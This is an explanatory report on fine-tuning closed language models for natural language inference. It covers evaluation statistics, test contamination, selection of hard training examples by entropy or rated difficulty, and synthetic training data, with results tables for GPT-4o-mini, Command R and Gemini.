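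Stacey and colleagues made **COPA-NLI** from Balanced COPA, a collection of questions about causes and effects. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues built Balanced COPA after finding that single words in the original COPA answers gave away which one was correct (*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, 2019). For each question, they added a second one with the same two answers but a premise that makes the other answer correct. In an example from *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021), the answers are that the sun was rising and that someone had cut the grass. The first answer explains a shadow on the lawn, and the second explains a well-groomed garden.

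COPA-NLI puts both answers into the hypothesis, as in "'It was fragile' is a more likely cause of this than 'It was small'", and the label is entailment or non-entailment. Every pair appears in both orders with opposite labels, so always predicting the same label scores 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 56.20%, only about six points higher.

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) introduced the **INLI** dataset in *Entailed Between the Lines*. They used Gemini-Pro to turn existing data on indirect answers and social norms into premises, each with one implied conclusion, and then to alter that conclusion to produce an explicit entailment, a neutral statement and a contradiction. The majority of three annotators agreed with the dataset's label on 93.5% of a sample of 200 examples. A T5 model trained on SNLI recognised 94.3% of the explicit entailments but only 50.0% of the implied ones.

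Stacey and colleagues put the implied entailments into INLI-I and everything else into INLI-NLI. Entailment is the only correct label in INLI-I, so a model that always answers "entailment" would score 100%. A higher INLI-I score may mean that the model draws better inferences or just that it answers "entailment" more often, and only the INLI-NLI score can help tell these apart. After fine-tuning, Gemini-2.0-Flash did much worse on INLI-I but half a point better on INLI-NLI, which supports the idea that it had become stricter about what counts as entailment.

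*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) started from the MNLI examples on which a model's confidence in the correct label varied most during training. GPT-3 wrote new examples with similar patterns, and people revised or labelled them. Of the 5,000 test examples, 2,397 are neutral, so always answering "neutral" scores 48%.

When two annotators chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one at random, which limits the accuracy a model can reach. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.60 (Cohen's kappa). Given WANLI's label proportions, this implies that they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the examples. A model that always gave one of the two annotators' labels would match the random choice on about half of those examples and score about 88% overall.

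Among the remaining sets, FEVER-NLI is the closest to fact-checking. In one example, the evidence describes *Savages* as an American film and the claim calls it exclusively German. One of SciTail's premises is an instruction to estimate the pH of several substances. MNLI's matched set uses the same genres as MNLI's own training data and its mismatched set uses different ones, but both are unfamiliar to a model trained only on SNLI's photo captions.

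Disputed labels can also limit how high a model scores on MNLI. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 of the MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, got wrong. All of them left some room for interpretation.

### The 70% threshold

The 70% threshold between the two groups applies only to the scores of fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. FEVER-NLI is just 1.2 points above it. Using fine-tuned Gemini-2.0-Flash's scores instead would move ANLI's first round and COPA-NLI to Standard-OOD, and using DeBERTa-large's would move FEVER-NLI to Challenge-OOD.

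Stacey and colleagues checked two other groupings, one with FEVER-NLI in Challenge-OOD and one with INLI-I in Standard-OOD. Their most successful selection method and their most complex synthetic data beat plain fine-tuning on both groups every time. The other results are less stable:

- The three simpler kinds of synthetic data are 0.7 to 1.2 points below plain fine-tuning on Challenge-OOD in the original grouping. Without INLI-I, they are 0.2 to 0.9 points above it.
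- The paper describes the selection methods as better than plain fine-tuning on Challenge-OOD in every grouping. Its own figures put one of them, which selects examples the model got wrong, slightly below in two of the three.

Including a test set with only one correct label in the average therefore changes the conclusion about whether simple synthetic data helps on hard inputs. Customers can avoid this problem by grouping their test sets by how they differ from the training data before scoring any model.

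### Variation between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Their scores on familiar inputs are usually close, but on unfamiliar inputs they can be far apart. The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. The standard error describes the uncertainty of their average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

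| Test set | Standard deviation | Standard error, 5 runs | Standard error, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| COPA-NLI | 2.3 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| SciTail | 3.4 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| INLI-I | 4.3 | 1.92 | 0.96 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. When a customer compares two training files, both averages are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either average. On INLI-I, with five runs per file, it is 2.7 points, so even a five-point difference could be chance. If the six Challenge-OOD sets vary independently, INLI-I accounts for about two thirds of the variance of their average.

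As a control, Stacey and colleagues replaced 1,500 of the 10,000 training examples with other randomly chosen SNLI examples, which shouldn't make any systematic difference. The SciTail average still fell from 72.55% to 69.56%. A customer who saw the same three-point fall after deliberately changing the data might easily have blamed the change.

At about $5 a run, fine-tuning five times on each of two training files costs about $50, and fine-tuning twenty times on each costs about $200. For many customers, that is cheaper than acting on a false result.

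The limited number of test examples is another source of error, and more runs don't reduce it. At 66% accuracy on 1,000 examples, as in ANLI's first round, it adds a standard error of 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same examples reduces the problem, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. Suppose that on 500 examples the first model alone is right on 40 and the second alone on 25, which puts the first ahead by 15 examples, or 3 points. The standard error of that difference is roughly the square root of 65, divided by 500, or 1.6 points, so even 500 examples per set can leave a three-point difference in doubt.

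### The bootstrap test

The bootstrap estimates how much a result might vary by drawing repeatedly from the scores already collected. For two training files with five runs each, it works like this:

1. Draw five scores at random from the first file's runs, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some scores will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the second file's runs.
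3. Subtract one average from the other and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If that interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The test is two-tailed, so it can detect a change in either direction.

With only five runs, this method has just 126 possible draws per file, ignoring order, and its interval is at least a tenth too narrow on average. Resampling the runs also captures only the variation in training. To test whether a result would hold on other test examples of the same kind, the customer has to resample the examples too. Stacey and colleagues used a two-tailed bootstrap but don't say whether they resampled runs, examples or both.

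With five runs, their best selection method beat plain fine-tuning by 1.45 points on Challenge-OOD, but the gain wasn't significant. The gain fell to 0.94 points with twenty runs, but it was significant.

The more training files the customer tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. If ten files make no real difference and the customer tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is about 40%. It is safer to choose one file using the development set and run the final test only on that one.

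### How much of the loss a change wins back

A gain of two points means more if fine-tuning had cost three points than if it had cost ten. The recovered share expresses the gain as a fraction of the loss:

recovered share = (changed data − plain fine-tuning) / (prompted − plain fine-tuning)

All three terms are accuracies on the same OOD test. In an invented example, the prompted model scores 70%, plain fine-tuning 62% and fine-tuning on the changed data 66%. The recovered share is (66 − 62) / (70 − 62), or 50%.

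This share is sensitive to errors in the prompted model's score. It would be 67% if the prompted model's true accuracy were 68%, and 40% if it were 72%. Customers should therefore run the prompted model several times too. The formula is also meaningless where fine-tuning caused no loss, as with Gemini on Standard-OOD.

The in-distribution score should always appear next to the recovered share, because a customer can recover 100% of the lost out-of-distribution performance by going back to the prompted model without fine-tuning. Accuracy on familiar inputs then also returns to its level before fine-tuning.

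### Splitting an average gain

An average can rise because a model has improved in general or because it has improved on one test set. To find out which, subtract the old score from the new one on each set, add up the differences and see what share of the total each set contributes. These are the twenty-run results for Stacey and colleagues' best selection method:

| Test set | Plain fine-tuning | Selected examples | Change |
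|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 66.10 | 66.90 | +0.80 |
| ANLI round 2 | 58.70 | 58.67 | −0.03 |
| ANLI round 3 | 55.09 | 55.58 | +0.49 |
| COPA-NLI | 56.45 | 60.89 | +4.44 |
| INLI-I | 60.38 | 60.25 | −0.13 |
| WANLI | 60.73 | 60.75 | +0.02 |

The changes add up to 5.59 points, and COPA-NLI contributes 4.44 of them, or 79%. Without COPA-NLI, the average gain falls from 0.93 points to 0.23. The significant gain on Challenge-OOD therefore comes mostly from comparing causes and effects, with a small improvement on two rounds of ANLI.

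A plain average also weights every test set equally. Three of the six Challenge-OOD sets are rounds of ANLI, so ANLI makes up half the score. For a customer, it makes more sense to weight each set by the share of future requests it represents. If 20% of unfamiliar requests will come from chat transcripts, the chat set should count for 20%.

### Test examples the model may have seen already

Most of these test sets have been public for years, and the providers don't disclose what their models trained on. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on some of the sets. This contamination can make a model look better on unfamiliar inputs than it is.

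Madaan and colleagues tried to measure the effect on NLI sets. They trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models with the Llama 3 architecture from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. For each test example, they calculated how much of the text consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in that data. They compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the examples with little overlap. On SNLI and MNLI they found almost no inflation in accuracy, even though many examples overlapped. On ANLI nearly every example overlapped, probably because the premises come from public text, so too few clean examples remained for a reliable comparison.

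This is only mildly reassuring about closed models. The smaller model never rose above chance on SNLI or MNLI, so there was hardly any accuracy for contamination to inflate. Matching exact sequences also misses paraphrases. The study covers only the first stage of training, but a provider may add NLI examples later, when it trains the model to follow instructions.

Publication dates are a more direct way to check whether a model saw the test data in training. Stacey and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, and INLI came out in January 2025, so the finished dataset is very unlikely to have been in the original training data, although its source material is older. Fine-tuning still lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on INLI-NLI from 87.30% to 80.21%. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs even when the model probably hadn't memorised the answers. COPA-NLI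 is less clear, because the format was new but the questions had been public since at least 2019.

Contamination probably distorts the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning more than the comparison between two training files for the same base model. Models trained on the two files start with the same memorised answers, so the difference between them should be fairly reliable. But if the prompted model has memorised some of the test answers and fine-tuning disrupts that memory, the measured drop in performance will be larger than the drop on new inputs.

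The best protection against contamination is a private test set, written after the base model's release and never published. It can copy the design of a public set, for example by pairing each conclusion that an article implies with one that it states outright. If the prompted model does much worse on the private set than on the public one, contamination is one explanation, but the private set may also be harder. An open model that predates the public set can help distinguish these explanations, because it can't have memorised either set. If it does equally well on both, they are probably about equally hard.

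To run the test, the customer has to send the questions to the provider, so the contract should rule out training on customers' requests. The answers should stay on the customer's systems. The customer should also search the training file for long word sequences that appear in any test set. This matters most when a language model wrote some of the training examples, since it may have reproduced public test questions from memory.

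## Selecting harder examples from the labelled data

With a test in place, the customer can start changing the training file. The cheapest change needs no new examples, only a different choice among the labelled ones. Most SNLI examples are easy, and Stacey and colleagues expected a model to do better on hard unfamiliar inputs if it trained on more of the hard ones. They kept the training budget, meaning the number of examples in the file, at 10,000 and replaced part of the file:

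1. Draw 10,000 labelled examples at random and fine-tune the base model on them.
2. Draw another 10,000 as a pool of candidates and score each one for difficulty.
3. For each of the three labels, take the 500 hardest candidates. That is 5% of the training-set size per label, or 1,500 examples in all.
4. Remove 500 examples of each label from the original file at random.
5. Add the 1,500 hard examples and fine-tune the base model again on the new file.

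Limiting the pool to 10,000 examples keeps the cost down, since scoring all of SNLI would take about 55 times as many requests. At the example price used earlier, $0.0003 per request, scoring the pool costs about $3, on top of about $5 for each fine-tuning job.

The customer has to add and remove the same number of examples for each label, because hard examples are rarely spread evenly across labels. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,500 hardest candidates were neutral and the customer added all 1,500. The share of neutral examples in the file would rise from a third to about 38%, and the model would probably answer "neutral" more often. That alone could raise its score on WANLI, where almost half the answers are neutral, and lower it on INLI-I, where every answer is entailment. The customer couldn't tell this effect from a change in how well the model handles hard inputs.

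With more labels, replacing 5% of the file per label becomes too much. A customer with ten labels would replace half the file, so it makes more sense to fix the total at about 15% and divide it among the labels.

### Four ways to find hard examples

Stacey and colleagues compared four selectors, which differ in what the customer needs to run them:

| Selector | Needs a tuned model first | Needs output probabilities | Requests for 10,000 candidates |
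|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | Yes | Yes | 10,000 |
| Rated difficulty | No | No | 10,000 |
| Misclassified examples | Yes | No | 10,000 |
| Joined hypotheses | No | No | None |

**Entropy** measures how evenly the tuned model divides its probability among the labels:

H = −Σ p(label) · ln p(label)

Here are two invented candidates:

| Candidate | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entropy |
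|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

For B, the three terms are 0.359, 0.367 and 0.285, which add up to 1.01. The maximum for three labels is 1.10, reached when each has a probability of one third. B would therefore probably go into the training file, and A would not. Services return probabilities for tokens, not labels. If each label starts with a different token, the customer can use those tokens' probabilities and rescale them to add up to one.

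The calculation doesn't use the human label. If an annotator had labelled A as a contradiction, the model would confidently disagree with the label, but the entropy would still be 0.15 and A would still not be selected. This is useful because the label is often wrong in such cases.

For **rated difficulty**, the prompted model reads each candidate with its label and scores its difficulty from 1 to 10. Many candidates will tie on such a short scale, so the customer needs a rule for choosing among them, such as drawing at random. Stacey and colleagues also tried adding scores for the correctness of the label and for the plausibility and fluency of the text. On Challenge-OOD, difficulty alone did best, at 60.46%. Adding correctness gave 59.82%, and adding all three gave 59.73%.

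**Misclassified examples** are the candidates that the tuned model gets wrong. There may not be 500 of them for each label. A model with 92.47% accuracy on SNLI would misclassify about 750 of 10,000 candidates, or 250 per label, so this selector probably replaced far fewer than 1,500 examples.

**Joined hypotheses** are new examples made from old ones. SNLI often has several hypotheses for the same premise, and Stacey and colleagues combined three at a time. The joined hypothesis is a contradiction if any part is a contradiction, an entailment if every part is an entailment, and neutral otherwise. With the premise about the nurse, "Someone in the ward is reading. The patient has gone home." is neutral, and adding "Nobody in the ward is reading." makes it a contradiction.

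This rule can give the wrong label when neutral statements exclude each other. "The patient has gone home" and "The patient is in the operating theatre" are both neutral, but they can't both be true. The joined hypothesis should be labelled a contradiction, but the rule labels it neutral.

### Earlier work on hard examples

Entropy selection is a substitute for a method that needs access to training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct label y of each training example after every epoch e. From E epochs they calculated two numbers:

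confidence: μ = (1/E) · Σ pₑ(y | x)

variability: σ = √[(1/E) · Σ (pₑ(y | x) − μ)²]

If the probabilities over five epochs are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the confidence is 0.54 and the variability is 0.24. Swayamdipta and colleagues called examples with high variability ambiguous. If the probability is 0.05 after every epoch, the confidence is 0.05 and the variability is zero. They called such examples hard to learn and found that many of them had the wrong label. Most examples in their datasets were easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability.

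They then trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of SNLI and tested it on NLI Diagnostics, a separate set sorted by linguistic phenomenon:

| Training data | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 |

The most ambiguous third did better than the full dataset on both tests, although these results are the best of three runs, not averages. On WinoGrande, a collection of pronoun puzzles, training on only the most ambiguous examples failed when they made up less than a quarter of the dataset. Replacing some of them with easy examples fixed the training but lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Stacey and colleagues' procedure avoids the risk of failed training because it leaves 85% of the file unchanged.

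A customer of a closed model usually sees only the final probabilities, so entropy measures how uncertain the model is after training, not how much its predictions changed during training. If the model was equally unsure about an example in every epoch, that example has high entropy but low variability.

The idea of using misclassified examples comes from Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues published in 2021. They trained a deliberately weak model, then trained again with more weight on the training examples it got wrong. A weak model relies heavily on shortcuts, so it tends to misclassify the examples where those shortcuts fail.

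Stacey and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on three open encoders in an earlier version of their paper, *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025). It lowered accuracy on Standard-OOD by 1.6 to 4.2 points. On Challenge-OOD, accuracy did not change for DeBERTa-base and fell by 0.7 and 1.8 points for the other two. The only gain was on HANS, the test set built around word overlap, where accuracy rose from 75.88% to 76.93% after training on MNLI. Just Train Twice may therefore help against a particular shortcut without improving accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in general.

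### Results for GPT-4o-mini

The scores below are averages of five runs, and random replacement is the control.

| Training data | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Random replacement | 92.55 | 59.51 | 79.16 |
| Highest entropy | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 |
| Joined hypotheses | 92.56 | 60.77 | 78.93 |
| Rated difficulty | 92.66 | 60.46 | 79.92 |
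| Misclassified examples | 92.32 | 59.39 | 78.62 |

Entropy selection had the highest score in every column. Its gain on Challenge-OOD was significant only with twenty runs. None of the other selectors made a significant difference there with five runs.

With five runs, entropy selection recovered 1.45 of the 5.13 points lost through fine-tuning on Challenge-OOD, or about 28%. With twenty runs, it recovered 0.94 of 5.18 points, or about 18%. The twenty-run figure is more reliable.

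On Standard-OOD, the gain from entropy selection was 0.65 points with five runs and 0.11 with twenty. SNLI accuracy didn't fall, so entropy selection doesn't appear to reduce accuracy on familiar inputs.

As in the twenty-run results, most of the Challenge-OOD gain comes from COPA-NLI, and this is true of other selectors too. These are the changes from plain fine-tuning with five runs, in points:

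| Selector | COPA-NLI | Average of the other five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | +7.48 | +0.25 |
| Joined hypotheses | +6.64 | +0.06 |
| Rated difficulty | +2.64 | +0.49 |
| Misclassified examples | +6.74 | −1.62 |

Random guessing scores 50% on COPA-NLI. If the model reliably answers some questions correctly and guesses on the rest, the twenty-run scores of 56.45% and 60.89% imply that the share it answers without guessing rose from about 13% to 22%, so it still guesses on most questions.

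Results also vary more between runs with these methods than with plain fine-tuning. The standard deviation on COPA-NLI was 2.3 points with plain fine-tuning, 5.5 with entropy selection and more than 7 with joined hypotheses or misclassified examples, so a customer who fine-tunes once can't count on the average gain.

Rated difficulty is ahead when COPA-NLI is excluded. It gained 1.0 to 1.5 points on each of the three ANLI rounds and lost 1.9 on INLI-I, where a change of that size could easily be chance. Neither its small lead over entropy selection nor entropy selection's first place in the overall average shows which method is better.

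The MNLI results more clearly support the idea that hard training examples help with hard inputs. In 2024, Cosma and colleagues had divided MNLI's matched test set into easy, ambiguous and hard examples. Selecting training data by entropy gained 1.1 points on the easy examples, 1.4 on the ambiguous ones and 1.7 on the hard ones. Selecting by rated difficulty gained 0.6, 0.4 and 2.0 points respectively. Training on joined hypotheses lost a point on the hard examples, so making hypotheses longer doesn't necessarily teach the model to handle difficult examples.

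### Wrong labels among the hard examples

Hard examples are more likely to have a wrong or disputed label, and selecting for difficulty raises the share of such labels, known as label noise. To measure it, Stacey and colleagues read 50 examples from each source, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10 and counted the labels that one of the authors disagreed with:

| Source | Average difficulty | Disputed labels |
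|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI data | 3.84 | 4% |
| Rated difficulty | 4.44 | 16% |
| Highest entropy | 5.26 | 24% |
| Misclassified examples | 5.92 | 54% |

With 50 examples per source, the gap between 16% and 24% could be due to chance, but the gap between 24% and 54% is too large to be. More than half of the misclassified examples may not have been the model's mistakes. This probably explains why the selector failed, even though a third of its examples also appeared in the entropy selection.

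The share of disputed labels in the whole file differs less between the two methods than these percentages do. Replacing 1,500 examples by entropy brings in about 360 disputed labels, and the other 8,500 examples have about 340, so 7% of the file is disputed. If about 750 examples were replaced with misclassified ones, about 8% of that file was disputed. The methods differ more in how many hard examples with good labels they add, with about 1,140 from entropy selection and about 350 from selecting misclassified examples.

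A disputed label isn't always a mistake, because NLI datasets follow different conventions. In the earlier version of the paper, Stacey and colleagues point out that "The boy has one head" counts as entailed in SNLI without any evidence in the premise. In SciTail, "One example of matter is water" isn't always entailed, although it is equally obvious. A borderline SNLI example may therefore teach the model SNLI's convention, which helps on SNLI but can hurt on a dataset with a different one.

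The obvious fix is to have people check the labels of the selected examples before training. At 10 cents per label, two people could check all 1,500 for $300. That costs far more than the fine-tuning but much less than checking the whole file. Stacey and colleagues didn't test corrected labels, so it isn't known how much this would help.

They tested an automatic filter, which kept an uncertain example only if the tuned model's prediction matched its label. With the filter, the score on Challenge-OOD fell from 61.07% to 59.51%, slightly below plain fine-tuning, while the score on Standard-OOD rose from 80.28% to 80.90%. The authors suggest that the remaining examples were less complex. The filter removes wrong labels, but it also removes every example that the model got wrong and could have learned from. COPA-NLI fell by 6.6 points, which again accounts for most of the drop on Challenge-OOD.

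### How much to replace

Replacing more of the file with high-entropy examples didn't increase the gain on Challenge-OOD:

| Share of the file replaced | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| 15% | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 |
| 30% | 92.73 | 59.41 | 81.11 |
| 45% | 92.61 | 60.21 | 81.31 |

Stacey and colleagues suggest that hard examples become over-represented when they replace too much of the file. Another possible reason is that the extra examples were easier. The pool has about 3,300 candidates per label. Taking 500 selects the most uncertain 15%, but taking 1,500 selects almost half, including many that are fairly easy for the model.

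The decline also depends on the two test sets that vary most between runs. The average on the other four Challenge-OOD sets stayed between 60.0% and 60.5% at every replacement rate, whereas INLI-I fell from 61.42% with plain fine-tuning to 55.94% at a 30% replacement rate. This makes it hard to tell whether 15% is the best rate or did best by chance.

On Standard-OOD, accuracy rose with every increase in the share of data replaced, reaching 1.7 points above plain fine-tuning at 45%. A customer whose unfamiliar inputs are no harder than the training data might therefore do better by replacing more. For hard unfamiliar inputs, 15% is a sensible starting point, and one further trial at 30%, evaluated on the development set, would show whether replacing more helps.

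Choosing which examples to remove made little difference. When Stacey and colleagues removed the lowest-entropy examples instead of random ones, accuracy fell from 61.07% to 60.68% on Challenge-OOD and hardly changed on Standard-OOD. Removing the examples with the lowest difficulty ratings raised accuracy on Challenge-OOD by 0.2 points and lowered it on Standard-OOD by 0.4. Random removal is simpler, and it keeps the remaining examples representative of the original data.

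### Training on MNLI and on mathematics

Entropy selection also worked when Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MNLI examples, which come from several genres of text instead of photo captions. For this test, they replaced the two MNLI sets in Standard-OOD with SNLI's development and test sets.

| Test set | Plain fine-tuning | Highest entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched (in-distribution) | 90.73 | 91.09 | +0.36 |
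| ANLI round 1 | 68.72 | 70.80 | +2.08 |
| ANLI round 2 | 56.56 | 58.68 | +2.12 |
| ANLI round 3 | 52.58 | 54.53 | +1.95 |
| COPA-NLI | 50.08 | 50.02 | −0.06 |
| INLI-I | 47.10 | 49.48 | +2.38 |
| WANLI | 65.54 | 65.57 | +0.03 |
| Challenge-OOD average | 56.76 | 58.18 | +1.42 |
| Standard-OOD average | 85.60 | 85.61 | +0.01 |

The average gain on Challenge-OOD is almost the same as with SNLI, but here none of it comes from COPA-NLI, and all three rounds of ANLI improve by about two points. This is better evidence that uncertain examples help with difficult inputs in general, although it comes from only five runs per file, with no reported significance test. The gain again recovers about 18% of the gap to the prompted score of 64.75%.

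The gain on COPA-NLI with SNLI may not mean that uncertain examples taught the model to compare causes. If they had, the score should have improved somewhat with MNLI too, but it stayed at chance.

In the mathematics experiment, replacing 15% of the training problems with high-entropy ones raised average OOD accuracy only from 19.11% to 19.26%. The training problems come from the Calc-Ape210k dataset and vary less in difficulty than SNLI's examples, so Stacey and colleagues also tried replacing half of them. This raised the average to 19.86% but lowered accuracy on Calc-Ape210k itself from 49.05% to 48.74%.

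Almost half of the 0.75-point gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 19.0%, or one more correct answer per run. The gain shrinks to about 0.3 points if every question counts equally instead of every collection. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the largest collections, fell by 0.7 points. These results are compatible with either a small benefit or no benefit outside NLI.

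### When the service gives no probabilities

Entropy selection needs output probabilities, which Stacey and colleagues couldn't get for Gemini or Command R. GPT-4o-mini was therefore the only model on which they tested all four selectors. A customer who can't get output probabilities has three main options.

Rated difficulty is the easiest method to use because it needs only one request per candidate and no tuned model. On GPT-4o-mini, it did about as well as entropy selection except on COPA-NLI, and it selected fewer examples with disputed labels. Before paying for all 10,000 ratings, the customer can rate 100 examples and read the highest-scoring ones, since a model may give high scores to examples that are just long or badly written.

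Repeated answers can replace the missing probabilities. The customer asks the tuned model the same question ten times, with the temperature (the setting for randomness in its answers) above zero, and calculates the entropy from how often each label appears. Six answers of "neutral" and four of "entailment" give an entropy of 0.67, while ten identical answers give zero. At $0.0003 per request, ten answers for each of 10,000 candidates cost $30. It is cheaper to ask three times and continue only if the answers differ, but this would miss a quarter of the examples on which the model is split evenly between two labels.

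No study has directly tested whether selecting harder examples improves OOD accuracy on a closed model. The nearest evidence is in *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of selecting 5,000 or 10,000 instructions from a pool of about 300,000. It fine-tunes two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tests them on a mixture of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness and multilingual questions. One method, ADG, favours instructions to which a model gives widely differing answers. It scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than random selection in three of the four settings and 1.5 points lower in the fourth.

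In that fourth setting, Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 instructions, random selection scored 65.6, matching the paper's method and beating all six other selectors. Sophisticated selectors can therefore lose to random selection, but most of these methods choose data to suit known target tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

The third option is to score the examples with a small open model, or proxy. Because the customer controls the proxy's training, they can use the original confidence and variability measures from dataset cartography. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*, tested whether examples selected by one model also help another. They trained various proxies on MNLI, used each to pick the most ambiguous third of the examples, and trained DeBERTaV3-large, a larger encoder, on that third alone.

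| Proxy | MNLI | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all of MNLI) | 91.15 | 59.90 | 45.10 | 42.08 |
| DeBERTaV3-small | 90.77 | 60.10 | 46.23 | 41.46 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 90.64 | 59.67 | 45.88 | 43.00 |
| ELECTRA-base | 90.28 | 60.75 | 47.30 | 42.92 |
| BERT-large | 89.37 | 62.00 | 48.60 | 44.73 |
| ELECTRA-small | 90.84 | 50.68 | 39.92 | 37.10 |

With most proxy models, training on the selected third of the data kept or slightly improved accuracy on ANLI. The best proxy was BERT-large, which is older and weaker than the model it selected data for. Its selection raised accuracy on ANLI by 2.1 to 3.5 points but lowered it on MNLI by 1.8. Du and colleagues suggest that a less capable model memorises fewer training examples, so the difficult ones stand out more.

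A proxy can also be too weak. With ELECTRA-small as the proxy, accuracy on the three ANLI rounds fell by 5 to 9 points. The high MNLI score listed for ELECTRA-small in the table is DeBERTaV3-large's score after training on the selected examples, and it does not reflect the drop on ANLI. Du and colleagues found that successful proxies usually classify a larger part of the data as easy, so a customer can compare several proxies on this measure before paying for a fine-tuning job.

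Small models may also be good enough for a different kind of selection. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (2024) describes a method that groups examples by how a small model's performance on them changes during training, then samples evenly from the groups. Two small models, with 124 and 160 million parameters, worked about equally well. However, the method is meant to reduce the data needed in a specialised field, and it selects for variety rather than difficulty. It may help a customer with many near-duplicates in their data, but it doesn't replace a test of OOD accuracy.

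All of these proxy results come from open models, and examples that are ambiguous for BERT may be easy for a much stronger closed model. Du and colleagues trained on the ambiguous third alone, while Stacey and colleagues replaced only 15% of the file. A customer who tries a proxy should therefore start with the smaller replacement and compare it with a random replacement of the same size and label balance. Five runs of this random control would cost about $25, at about $5 each.

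## Constructing synthetic training examples

Selection can only use examples the customer already has. Every SNLI premise is a photo caption, so even the hardest SNLI example has nothing about contracts or chemistry. A language model can write examples on such subjects cheaply. Stacey and colleagues had the untuned model write and label new examples, then replaced part of the human-labelled data with them:

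1. Choose the subjects. They used 51 short descriptions, such as "about railways", "giving orders on a submarine" and "extract from Poirot", and avoided the domains of their test sets.
2. Prompt the untuned model for a premise that fits one of the descriptions.
3. Prompt it for a hypothesis to go with that premise.
4. Have it label the pair eight times, with three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Discard the pair unless all eight labels agree.
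5. Replace 500 human examples of each label with synthetic ones, so that the file stays at 10,000 examples.

They made three versions of the data:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Short-simple | One sentence | No special guidance |
| Long-simple | Four sentences | No special guidance |
| Long-complex | Four sentences | One of six strategies, most of which involve two sentences of the premise |

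### Building a long-complex example

Suppose the description is "about railways" and the model writes this premise: "The branch line closed in 1964. Volunteers reopened it in 1981. Steam trains run on it from April to October. A diesel railcar takes over in winter."

The paper's appendix gives two strategies for each label. In one strategy for contradictions, the model picks two sentences at random and writes a hypothesis that contradicts the first, agrees with the second and mentions something related to it. If it picks the sentences about the steam trains and the railcar, it might write, "The railcar takes over in winter because the steam trains stop at the end of August." The railcar does take over in winter, but the steam trains run until October, so the label is contradiction. A model that only looks for matching words would probably answer "entailment".

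The strategies for the other labels could give these hypotheses for the same premise:

| Strategy | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Relate to two sentences without following from them | The volunteers who reopened the line also drive the railcar. | Neutral |
| Follow from two sentences together | The line uses a different kind of train in January than in July. | Entailment |

A short-simple example might pair "Steam trains run on the line from April to October" with "Steam trains run on the line in June", and one comparison is enough to label it.

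### Results on three models

Each score is the average of five fine-tuning runs:

| Model | Training data | SNLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Human only | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| | Short-simple | 92.47 | 58.81 | 83.29 |
| | Long-simple | 92.53 | 58.43 | 82.46 |
| | Long-complex | 92.26 | 60.87 | 82.24 |
| Command R | Human only | 91.14 | 59.48 | 82.51 |
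| | Short-simple | 91.04 | 56.45 | 83.64 |
| | Long-complex | 91.22 | 58.24 | 83.78 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Human only | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| | Short-simple | 92.54 | 64.40 | 83.63 |
| | Long-complex | 92.59 | 68.72 | 83.53 |

Every kind of synthetic data raised accuracy on Standard-OOD and left accuracy on SNLI almost unchanged. On Challenge-OOD, the simple versions lowered accuracy for every model. Long-complex data raised it significantly for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini but lowered it by 1.2 points for Command R.

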